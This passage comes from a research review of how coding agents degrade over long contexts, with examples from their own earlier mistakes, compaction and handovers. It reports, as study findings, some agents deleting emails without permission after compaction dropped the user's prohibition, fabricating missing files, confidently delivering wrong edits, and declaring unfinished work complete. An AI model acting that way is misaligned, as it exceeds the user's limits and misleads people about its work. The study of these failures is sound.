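According to Anthropic, the episodes of Opus 5 covered a range of lengths up to the full window. Agents can therefore do a great deal of correct work in very long sessions. But the scores aren't broken down by length, so a moderate decline late in each session could go unnoticed. The gain from later episodes doesn't establish such a decline, because a fresh context also came with more time to work.

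Overall rankings tell us even less about the effect of context length. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives that model 61 points on an index of nine evaluations, only one of which, AA-LCR, tests reasoning over long documents. A model could score well overall with an average result on that test.

### Does quality drop at 100,000 tokens?

Many developers use the rule of thumb that a model becomes less reliable beyond about 100,000 tokens, however large its advertised window is. Garrit (2026), in *Don't trust large context windows*, calls the range below this boundary the "smart zone" and the range above it the "dumb zone", in which the model starts to forget what the user told it. Garrit takes both terms from a video and cites Chroma's study and the RULER benchmark as support, but offers no new measurements.

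Neither source shows a boundary there. Chroma's accuracy curves decline at different rates for different models and questions. Its chat histories came in only two lengths, 300 and 113,000 tokens, so they can't show where between those lengths a threshold might lie. Du and colleagues ran GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER at six lengths.

| Input length, tokens | First task | Second task |
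|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,000 | 90.4% | 71.2% |
| 8,000 | 87.2% | 71.4% |
| 16,000 | 88.8% | 69.4% |
| 32,000 | 87.8% | 68.4% |
| 64,000 | 87.8% | 67.0% |
| 128,000 | 88.2% | 63.2% |

The score on the first task hardly declines after 8,000 tokens. On the second, it falls gradually from 8,000 tokens, with the largest drop, 3.8 points, between 64,000 and 128,000. GPT-4o was already an old model when the rule of thumb appeared in May 2026.

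The attention calculation gives no reason to expect a fixed boundary either. In a single head, the relevant token's weight falls to one half when N equals e raised to the gap in scores, which is 22,000 tokens for a gap of 10 and 163,000 for a gap of 12. That point therefore depends on how clearly the relevant text stands out, which varies with the question and the model.

The results also contradict a universal limit on context length. Small models lost accuracy with only 7,500 tokens of filler, while the agents tested by Mohammadi and colleagues followed all sixteen rules at 140,000 tokens. Anthropic's test settings for Opus 5 don't suggest a limit of 100,000 tokens either. The harness compacted the context at 200,000 tokens in one web-search test and allowed up to a million tokens without compaction in another.

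Developers may still be right that their sessions get worse at around 100,000 tokens. By then, a session has usually collected outdated copies of edited files, failed attempts and the remains of earlier tasks. Starting a new session removes all of these along with the length, so an improvement afterwards doesn't show which of them was responsible. Keeping sessions below 100,000 tokens takes little effort and probably helps, but the claim that models themselves become unreliable at that length has little support.

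### What length a user can rely on

The answer depends on what the agent has to do with the text. A user can reasonably rely on a current model to follow an explicit rule, or to use a value that the task refers to by name, in contexts of up to about 140,000 tokens. Mohammadi and colleagues tested no longer contexts, and the models had not started to fail at that length. The tests covered few models, though, and models may be less reliable at following a rule that the surrounding code contradicts.

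No tested context length is safe when the agent has to find something from an indirect description or pick the current version out of several similar ones. Chroma saw accuracy decline gradually in such cases as the context grew, and more steeply with distractors. Newer models are probably better at this, but it is unclear by how much. A user who knows which file matters can help by naming it, which turns an indirect search into a direct one.

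Users shouldn't rely on a model's reading of a very long context for work that depends on many scattered details, such as finding every place that a change to a function will affect. Even Mythos Preview fell well short of a perfect score on GraphWalks above 256,000 tokens. A coding agent can instead run a search that lists every call to the function and work through the results, an option the benchmark doesn't measure. For exact copying, it can run a command that copies the file without mistakes at any length.

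An agent can work for much longer when it is writing a program with good tests. The ProgramBench agents produced mostly correct software with up to a million tokens per session. When an agent can run the program, it can catch many errors that a long context might cause, so the ProgramBench results are much weaker evidence for code without tests.

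## How do an agent's own earlier mistakes steer its later steps?

A coding agent's own guesses, failed edits and wrong conclusions stay in its context along with the user's files. Suppose an agent blames a cache for a login bug caused by a wrong expiry time. It gives this diagnosis in a message, then adds a comment about the cache to the code. When it reopens the file, it reads its own comment as tool output. If the harness compacts the session, the summary may repeat the wrong diagnosis as fact.

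One mistake can lead to others because the agent builds on it, for example by calling a nonexistent function it made up earlier. Any programmer's mistakes can spread this way. But a mistake in the context may also make the model more likely to fail at steps that don't depend on it, because the model continues the kind of text it has been given, and text with some errors often contains more.

### If errors were independent

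In the simplest calculation, every step has the same chance of success, p, regardless of earlier steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to give H, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s:

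H = ln s ÷ ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a 693-step task, so a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy lets it handle tasks ten times as long.

Real coding agents often do better than this because they can fix a mistake when a test fails, but they do worse if each mistake makes another more likely.

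### If one error makes the next more likely

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple version of this dependence. Each earlier error adds a fixed amount, c, to the chance of failure at every later step. If the chance is q with a clean history, the average chance at step t is

q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

The table uses invented values, with q at 1% and c at 2 percentage points.

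| Step | Chance of error, independent | Chance of error, dependent | Average errors so far, independent | Average errors so far, dependent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.1% | 1.00 | 3.12 |

The chance of a flawless run is still 37%, because errors can't affect later steps until one has occurred. The other runs average 1.6 errors if errors are independent and 4.9 if earlier errors make later ones more likely. An agent that can recover from one or two mistakes may not recover from five.

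The formula is only an illustration. The paper doesn't fit it to data, and the formula stops making sense once the predicted chance of error passes 100%. Only experiments can show whether c is above zero in real models.

### Wrong answers in the history

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored each addition separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit.

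Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the calculation that treats turns as independent doesn't account for.

This decline could come from the growing length of the input or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. But at the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

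Larger models coped with long histories, but not with errors in them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this has the same source as in-context learning, since a history of wrong sums gives the model examples of how to get sums wrong.

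With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. One possible cause is their training, which rewards right answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the history left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they had less of their old work to copy. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes.

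### Reasoning models still follow a wrong draft

Adding numbers is an easy case, because the model can do each addition without looking at how it did the earlier ones. But an agent that retries a failed fix has its previous attempt at the same problem in its context window.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. They used problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. For six of the models, the table shows the average score across four sets of competition mathematics problems.

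| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The two commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, lost no more than about three points on average, while the open models in the table lost 14 points or more. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so the commercial models' small losses are uncertain. Cheng and colleagues tested those two models only on mathematics. On a test of reasoning about code, a single wrong draft reduced GPT-OSS-120B's score from 89.2% to 81.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 75.8% to 54.9%.

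Qwen3-32B used reasoning in both experiments. Wrong answers in its history had no effect on it in the addition task, but it lost 16 points in mathematics in this experiment. This is probably because the reasoning models ignored their earlier totals in the addition task, while the prompt here made them read the draft closely.

The researchers also measured how much the new solutions resembled the drafts. They used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the distance between two answers is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Models gave answers closer to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they hadn't. They rarely copied the draft outright, but they tended to keep its structure.

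Even when the models were told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy it, they scored well below their results without a draft on most of the tests. In a separate experiment, GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round of revising its own answer. Its accuracy rose when it instead solved each problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer.

### Repeating the same mistake

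An agent that is stuck may fail the same way several times. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested how earlier failures affect the next attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, they chose 50 programming problems that it had failed on its first try and built a conversation in which the assistant had already given a wrong solution in each of five turns. This reduced accuracy on the next attempt by 36% on average. A single wrong solution suggested by the user reduced it by 45%.

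In the study's smaller open models, the effect grew with the number of earlier mistakes. On multiple-choice questions, one mistake reduced their accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five reduced it by 24% to 62%. After ten repetitions on one set of difficult science questions, 75% to 99% of their wrong answers matched the one the researchers had inserted, compared with about a third if the models had chosen evenly among the three wrong options. The inserted answer was a random wrong option, so the models weren't simply making an error they were already prone to.

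A model that reliably solved a problem on its own could still get it wrong after seeing a mistaken answer, so its success without the error was a poor predictor of whether the error would mislead it.

The same thing happens with correct code. Nam and colleagues gave the models working but unusual solutions to five programming problems, presented as the assistant's earlier answers, and had each model solve every problem 50 times. On one problem, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 27 different programs without the earlier solution and the same program all 50 times with it. This does no harm if the earlier program works, but if it has failed, the agent is less likely to try something else when it needs to.

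The conversations in this study contained no error messages or test results, and nobody told the models that their earlier answers were wrong. A coding agent usually gets such feedback, so its accuracy probably falls by less than 36%. But an agent that never tests its work lacks most of this feedback, as these models did.

### Guessing before all the requirements are known

Many of an agent's mistakes start with a guess about what the user wants. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, it might first describe only what a function should calculate, and in later turns add how to handle empty input and what format to return. Fifteen models worked on six kinds of task, including Python programming and database queries, in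 more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

When the models got the instruction one piece at a time, their average performance was 39% lower than when they got it all at once. In programming, GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 97.4 to 68.1, and the reasoning model o3's from 86.4 to 53.0. The models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a list, so the splitting itself did little harm.

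Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied much more from one conversation to the next.

Reducing the randomness in the models' choice of tokens did not fix this. When GPT-4o had the full instruction, minimizing randomness cut the gap between its good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8. In the split conversations, where small differences in an early reply can change everything that follows, the gap was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user's randomness at the minimum too.

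Models also scored lower when they gave their first full answer early. In programming and mathematics, those that attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9, and those that waited until the last fifth averaged 64.4. This is a correlation, and some instructions may both invite early guesses and be harder. But models that answered early did worse even though they had more chances to get it right, since a conversation continued after a wrong answer and ended as soon as one was correct.

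Correct programs from the split conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from the full instruction. Laban and colleagues attribute the extra length to assumptions that the models made early on and failed to remove.

Another test comes closest to isolating the effect of the conversation history. The researchers repeated the user's requirements to two models, either all together at the end or cumulatively in every turn.

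| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete, in its original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, each turn repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contained everything in the second row's list, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than in the second row, and GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower. The main difference was the conversation before that message, which included the models' own premature answers. That conversation also made the input longer, but most of these conversations were short.

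The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were also a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions. A wrong assumption about what the user wants is harder to detect than an arithmetic error, because nothing in the conversation contradicts it until the user states the relevant requirement.

Later work disagrees about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misread the user's intent and that their ability to do the task is unaffected. They could recover much of the loss by addressing that misreading. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even the strongest models still did worse in such conversations in May 2026. Training small models to respond to a split instruction as they would to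 a complete one brought them to between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance, so the loss isn't an inevitable result of conversation.

### Agents that repeated old actions

A coding agent's behavior on SWE-bench prompted Chroma's tests of how input length affects 18 models. The researcher running the agent noticed that its choices made less sense as a run went on. It repeated the same mistake several times and forgot important information from earlier. The effects of earlier mistakes could explain this behavior at least as well as input length, but the researcher didn't count such cases or test what caused them.

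In March 2025, the independent developer Joel Zhang began streaming an agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to play *Pokémon Blue*. Google writes in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the model, that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal, and the length of the context may have contributed separately from the past actions in it.

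The agent also pursued goals it could never reach. In the game, the player has to give a thirsty guard a drink. Lemonade works in the 1996 original, but a 2004 remake requires tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The agent was playing the original, yet it spent many hours looking for tea. The mistake probably came from the model's parametric memory, which would have included guides to both versions. Once finding tea was in the agent's goals and summaries, the agent kept reading it as part of its own plan.

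The agent still finished the game, after 813 hours. A second run with a finished harness took 406.5 hours. For that run, the developer told the model to act as a player completely new to the game, which Google thinks may have reduced such errors. A coding agent that confuses two versions of a library could make the same kind of mistake, though it can usually check which version is installed.

Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that repeated earlier mistakes contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They note that whether a step was wrong is often a matter of opinion. None of the benchmarks tests programming, and runs that fail for other reasons may also become repetitive.

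### Breunig's four kinds of context failure

The search for the tea is a standard example of "context poisoning", one of four kinds of failure that the writer Drew Breunig described in 2025. Breunig still uses all four in *The State of Context Engineering* (2026). The examples in the table apply them to coding agents.

| Failure | Breunig's definition | Example in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | A false statement enters the context and the model keeps referring to it | The agent keeps working from its wrong diagnosis of a bug |
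| Distraction | The context grows so long that the model relies on it too much and neglects what it knows from training | The agent repeats an old command instead of making a new plan |
| Confusion | Unneeded information influences the answer | Notes from another project affect the design |
| Clash | Parts of the context contradict each other | CLAUDE.md asks for `print` and a skill asks for `logging` |

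These names describe what went wrong better than they explain why. An agent that retries a failed fix for an hour could be affected by poisoning, distraction or both, and a reader can't tell which from the transcript alone. The experiments with invented histories are more informative because they change one cause at a time.

Breunig recalls that in 2024 many developers hoped very large context windows would let them put everything in the prompt and leave the model to sort it out. The October 2026 review argues that developers still need to manage the context, even though models have improved. Training models for new abilities also creates new problems for the people who build harnesses.

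### Should failed attempts stay in the context?

Within a session, a coding agent can learn from a failure only through the text in its context. The agent may try a failed fix again if the harness deletes every trace of it, but may also copy the failed fix if the harness keeps everything.

Error messages are the easiest part of a failed attempt to justify keeping in context. In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents that followed stale paths nearly always recovered, because the output usually showed that the folder didn't exist. Hiding such messages before the agent has dealt with the problem would remove its best evidence that something is wrong.

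The benefit of keeping the failed attempt itself is more doubtful. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at runs in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the two Nemotron models did about as well as they had without a draft, and sometimes better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. The comparison is also biased in favour of the draft, since the runs in which a model recognises an error are probably its better runs.

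A model can also keep the useful parts of an earlier draft and remove the rest. Cheng and colleagues had each model write a general strategy before it saw the draft, then use that strategy to pick out the draft's correct and useful steps. Across six models and three sets of problems, the filtered draft gave better results than the original in all 18 combinations, but better results than no draft in only five. With filtered drafts, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% on one mathematics set, compared with 65.5% with the originals and 80.4% with none. Part of that gain may come from the extra strategy step. Having the model rewrite the draft directly was less reliable, probably because the errors influenced the rewriting too.

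Training a model to ignore bad attempts can help, but it can also make the model use good ones less. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it found an error in a draft. On one mathematics set, its score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had reached without a draft. On another, it rose by only two points. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with inserted mistakes. This helped the models keep their original accuracy when an earlier answer was wrong, but it did not reliably make them better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts, which also requires finding a new solution.

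These studies leave out the case that matters most to a coding agent, a failed edit followed by a specific error message. An error such as "missing argument: `region`" gives a model far more information than "This draft is wrong". For now, it is probably most reasonable to keep a short record of what the agent tried and what happened, without the full code of the attempt. For example, the note "Clearing the cache did not fix the login bug; the token still expires after five minutes" rules out one explanation and suggests another, without including code that the agent might copy.

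The record should include the test result as well as the agent's explanation of it. In the Pokémon run, the harness had the agent summarise its progress every 100 turns, and the false goal stayed in the summaries.

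## How can the effect be detected and reduced?

An agent's outdated code looks the same whether it came from an old file, a stale instruction, the model's training or the agent's own earlier guess. A developer can test whether a particular file was responsible by changing only that file and rerunning the task several times.

### Testing a suspected file

The comparison needs three versions of the repository: one with the file as it is, one with it corrected and one without it.

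1. Keep everything else the same, including the starting commit, the wording of the task, the model, the harness and their settings. Give each run a fresh copy of the repository, and clear any notes that the agent keeps between sessions.
2. In the version without the file, also remove any instruction to read it, because an agent may behave differently when it looks for a file and finds nothing.
3. Before the first run, decide what will count as following the file, such as a call to `fetch_user` in the new code.
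4. Run every version equally often, alternating between them.
5. Record the agent's actions as well as the test results. These include the files it opened, the commands that failed and the old and new names in the finished code.

Test results alone would have missed the stale lines in the 732-run study, because the agents fixed nearly every bug anyway.

Alternating matters because a company that hosts a model can change how it runs the model over time. For this reason, Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, mixed the order of their runs on a hosted model. They also had three fresh copies of Claude Opus score the finished code in shuffled order, after blacking out words that could reveal a run's condition.

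Here is an example with invented numbers, for an agent that may have copied an old pattern from one file.

| Version of the file | Runs that used the old pattern |
|---|---:|
| As it is | 12 of 20 |
| Corrected | 2 of 20 |
| Absent | 3 of 20 |

The first and last rows compare runs with and without the file. If the file had no effect, the same 15 of these 40 runs would have used the old pattern anyway, and only chance would decide how many fell into each group. By Fisher's exact test, chance would split them at least as unevenly as 12 and 3, in either direction, about 0.8% of the time (p = 0.008), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The corrected file, which had the new pattern, didn't have the same effect, which suggests that the old content was the cause. The 3 runs that used the old pattern without the file must have got it from somewhere else, perhaps from training, so deleting the file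 would not get rid of it completely.

With only five runs of each version, 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 gives p = 0.52, although the percentages are nearly the same as before. If the file had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the result doesn't show whether the file has an effect. Five runs are enough only when the effect is nearly total, since 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 also gives p = 0.008. Woolford and Suzuki calculated that they needed 35 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 70%.

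A developer who tests many files will also get false alarms. With ten harmless files and the usual threshold of p = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 40%.

A log of the files an agent opened can't replace this comparison. Mohammadi and colleagues tried to estimate from such logs whether agents had the facts they needed. When the researchers withheld more facts, agents tried more often to read the missing files, so the logs showed more reading. An early version of the measure gave a perfect score when every fact was missing, because it counted files that the agents had made up.

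### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Asking an agent why it used an old pattern is quick, but the answer may be wrong. Woolford and Suzuki could read the full reasoning of the model they mainly tested, Qwen3.8-27B, and found that it sometimes misidentified the source of its information. In one run, after the harness had replaced the session's history with a summary, the agent wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no way to do something. That claim came from the summary, and the agent's earlier work had suggested the opposite. In another, the agent cited its shortened history for a detail that wasn't in it. Users of commercial models have even less to check, because the companies hide the reasoning or show only a summary of it.

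Engineers at the music service Spotify, however, report in *Background Coding Agents* that an agent is surprisingly good at saying what was missing from its prompt, and they recommend asking it after a session. They also admit that they work mostly by intuition and have no structured way to compare prompts.

These experiences may be compatible. An agent that failed to find a build command can see the search in its transcript, but the transcript doesn't record how an old file influenced its choice of pattern. In either case, the agent's answer can suggest which file to test.

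### What agents do when a fact is missing

Some agents reliably report when information they need is missing. Mohammadi and colleagues deleted every file that held a value the task needed, then recorded whether the agent said it was blocked.

| Model and harness | Said it was blocked | Made up the missing file | Carried on in another way |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
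| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 0 of 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 | 0 | 6 |

Agents that carried on typically left placeholders or guessed the values. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 produced a confident but wrong migration every time. The samples are small, but a separate set of 96 runs with Haiku gave a rate of 13.5%, close to that of the first eight runs.

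A stale file is a different problem from a missing fact, because it contains an answer. An agent that always reports missing facts may still follow an outdated one without comment, so its silence doesn't mean its sources are current. The table is still useful for choosing remedies, because most remedies remove text from the context and any of them can remove something the agent needs. In that case, Opus would probably have asked for the missing value, while GPT-5 would have delivered a wrong edit that looked finished.

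### Compaction

Compaction can clear outdated file contents and failed attempts out of a long session. The best results come from methods that cut text without rewriting it. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a method that drops tool outputs of more than 500 characters, shortens the agent's thoughts to 300 characters and keeps a short form of each tool call. Each compaction discards what the previous one kept. If the agent needs a file again, it can repeat the call and get the current contents.

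They compared this with summaries that the model, Kimi K2.6, wrote on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

| Context limit, tokens | Summary: tasks solved | Summary: cost per task | Cutting: tasks solved | Cutting: cost per task |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32,000 | 58.4% | $0.24 | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| 16,000 | 55.5% | $0.26 | 61.4% | $0.19 |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | $0.60 | 50.0% | $0.25 |

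Kimi solved 59.2% of tasks at $0.40 each with its full window and no compaction. The cutting method solved about two points more, but that gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it could be chance. The cost saving is clearer, as is the six-point advantage over summaries at 16,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved 73.9% of tasks with its full window, 71.9% at 16,000 tokens and 67.6% at 8,000.

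Nguyen and colleagues suggest that removing stale text sometimes improves an agent's work. These benchmarks can't confirm that, because compaction removed useful and stale text together.

A summary loses information partly because the harness has to write it before the next question arrives, so it can't select what that question will need (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). Each later summary is based on the earlier one, so it can only lose more. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tosses coins and has to remember every result. If its summary has a limited size, the agent must eventually forget some. The paper concludes that a harness can store the history outside the context and let the agent look things up.

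The instructions for a summary also affect what it keeps. The summary prompt in *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of software maintenance, covers the task, the relevant files, the changes made, the commands with their results, and the next steps. It has no heading for approaches the agent has rejected or limits the user has set.

### When compaction drops a decision or a limit

Woolford and Suzuki studied a session in Pi, an open-source harness. Text copied from Pi's screen had stray line breaks and spaces, and the user wanted an extension to fix this. The agent worked out that an extension could intercept Pi's own copy function, and decided to build one that did. After the harness compacted the session, the agent instead built a workaround and told the user that the copy function couldn't be intercepted.

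The researchers restored the session to the moment before compaction and continued it many times, changing only how the harness shortened the history.

| What the harness did | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---:|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Kept all of the agent's messages word for word | 24 of 35 |
| Kept only recent messages, with a digest of the rest | 12 of 35 |
| Wrote a summary (Pi's default) | 13 of 35 |

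The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the model writing the summary doesn't see. In 26 of the 35 summaries, that model stated without qualification that an extension couldn't do what the agent had just decided to do. Compaction can therefore introduce false statements as well as lose information.

With GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs with a word-for-word record and in none of 20 with a summary. All 20 summaries described the investigation as finished. Woolford and Suzuki designed the word-for-word method themselves. They also chose this session because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the rates compare the methods in a difficult case and don't show how often compaction derails ordinary sessions.

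Compaction can also drop a user's prohibitions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted none before compaction. Afterwards, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the prohibition. Repeating the prohibition after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13.

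Across the methods and settings tested, summaries and other shortened histories kept an average of 17% of such limits. On 126 limits from real GitHub issues, paired with long coding sessions, no method kept more than 28.6%. Most of the models were small or open, but GPT-5.4 mini's results also varied, from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the kind of conversation.

Wang and colleagues then had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of limits, which they added to the summary. The list contained more than 90% of the limits, and models complied with 93% to 96% of them in multiple-choice tests. Such a list needs a way to drop limits the user has withdrawn, or it becomes another source of stale instructions. In Claude Code, users can also put a lasting limit in the project's root CLAUDE.md, which the harness reloads after every compaction.

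### A fresh session with a written handover

Starting a new session removes the whole conversation, including the agent's wrong guesses. The new agent then reads a handover note on what the old one did. HumanLayer's *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* recommends a related habit of deliberately condensing the context repeatedly during the work. It reports good results on a 300,000-line Rust project, but these come from experience rather than a controlled comparison.

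In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and had a second agent take over. The second agent always received the same files, but the information it got about the first agent's work varied. KC and Budathoki measured the second agent's effort by the median number of events, counting both its actions and the outputs they returned.

| What the second agent received | Qwen: solved | Gemma: solved | Devstral: solved | Qwen: events | Gemma: events | Devstral: events |
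|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Files only | 46.4% | 42.5% | 34.3% | 99 | 49 | 175 |
| Files and a free-form summary | 51.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% | 53 | 33 | 123 |
| Files and notes under fixed headings | 50.8% | 43.6% | 44.8% | 55 | 39 | 125 |
| Files and the full log | 52.5% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 41 | 21 | 73 |

Notes reduced the median number of events by 20% to 46%. They also raised the share of solved tasks, but only Devstral's gain was statistically significant. All three models are open and have 24 to 31 billion parameters, so stronger agents might reconstruct the missing history more easily.

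This experiment compares a handover with no handover, so its results don't show whether a user in the middle of a bad session should continue or start again with a note. They do suggest that history is often worth having, since the full log gave the best results even though it included the first agent's mistakes. The prompt may have helped by presenting the log as historical evidence and telling the second agent to check the repository. Many of the first agents were also on the right track when the researchers stopped them, and at 61 of the 181 points they had already fixed the bug.

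Handovers can fail because the new agent doesn't receive all the information it needs. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), a length limit cut off 284 of 739 summaries. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes a task where part of the agent's progress was in a database outside the repository. New agents that received only the code changes succeeded in none of five runs, the same as when they started over. With a copy of the whole machine, they succeeded in four of five.

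A fresh session also keeps the old session's files. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 cases where an agent had declared its work complete but the work failed hidden tests. They gave the resulting files to another agent with the original request and no sign that the first attempt had failed. For five current models, including GPT-6 Sol, the solve rate on tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, was 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started from the untouched repository.

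The new agents tended to accept the work they inherited. In most of the failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed before and after the agent's turn, although the same models could pass most of them from a clean start. One agent looked through the inherited changes, ran the project's own tests and submitted the work without editing a file. The unfinished code was convincing because half of the inherited DeepSWE repositories already passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests.

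A user who doubts earlier work should therefore tell the new agent so, or revert both the changes and the conversation. Li and colleagues also mention Recovery-Bench, an earlier benchmark in which more context from a failed attempt could make the next agent do worse. A short note on what failed may be safer than a full log of the attempt.

### Subagents

A subagent returns only its result, so using one should help most when a task requires a lot of searching and the answer is short.

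Dividing the editing among subagents is riskier. Mohammadi and colleagues compared runs with and without subagents on two tasks. The first was the padded Pydantic migration described earlier, where changes in one file have to match changes in others. The second was a set of twelve independent fixes, each with its own test.

| Task | Codex, subagents | Codex, one agent | Claude Code, subagents | Claude Code, one agent |
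|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Connected changes | 2 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Independent fixes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The pattern makes sense, because two subagents can each make a reasonable choice that conflicts with the other's. But nine Codex runs are very few, and the difference between 2 of 6 and 3 of 3 could be due to chance (Fisher's test, p = 0.17). On the independent fixes, subagents cut Claude Code's time by about 30%, from 167.5 seconds to 116.

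Subagents can be expensive, and their cost is easy to miss. Codex records and bills each one separately, and Mohammadi and colleagues found that total token use was about three times the main agent's count.

No one has tested whether subagents protect the main agent from misleading files. If a subagent reads an obsolete module and reports that the project uses that module's pattern, the main agent gets the wrong conclusion without seeing the code that might have raised doubts. Asking subagents to name the files behind each claim would at least let the main agent check those files.

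### Narrower retrieval

A retrieval tool can reduce distraction by adding fewer and shorter passages to the prompt, which can also make room for needed code. In *VITAL-RAG*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 16,490 code-completion tasks in which the needed passage was known. In one standard setup, the five selected results included that passage in 64.2% of tasks, but the complete passage fitted into the 4,096-token prompt in only 39.6%.

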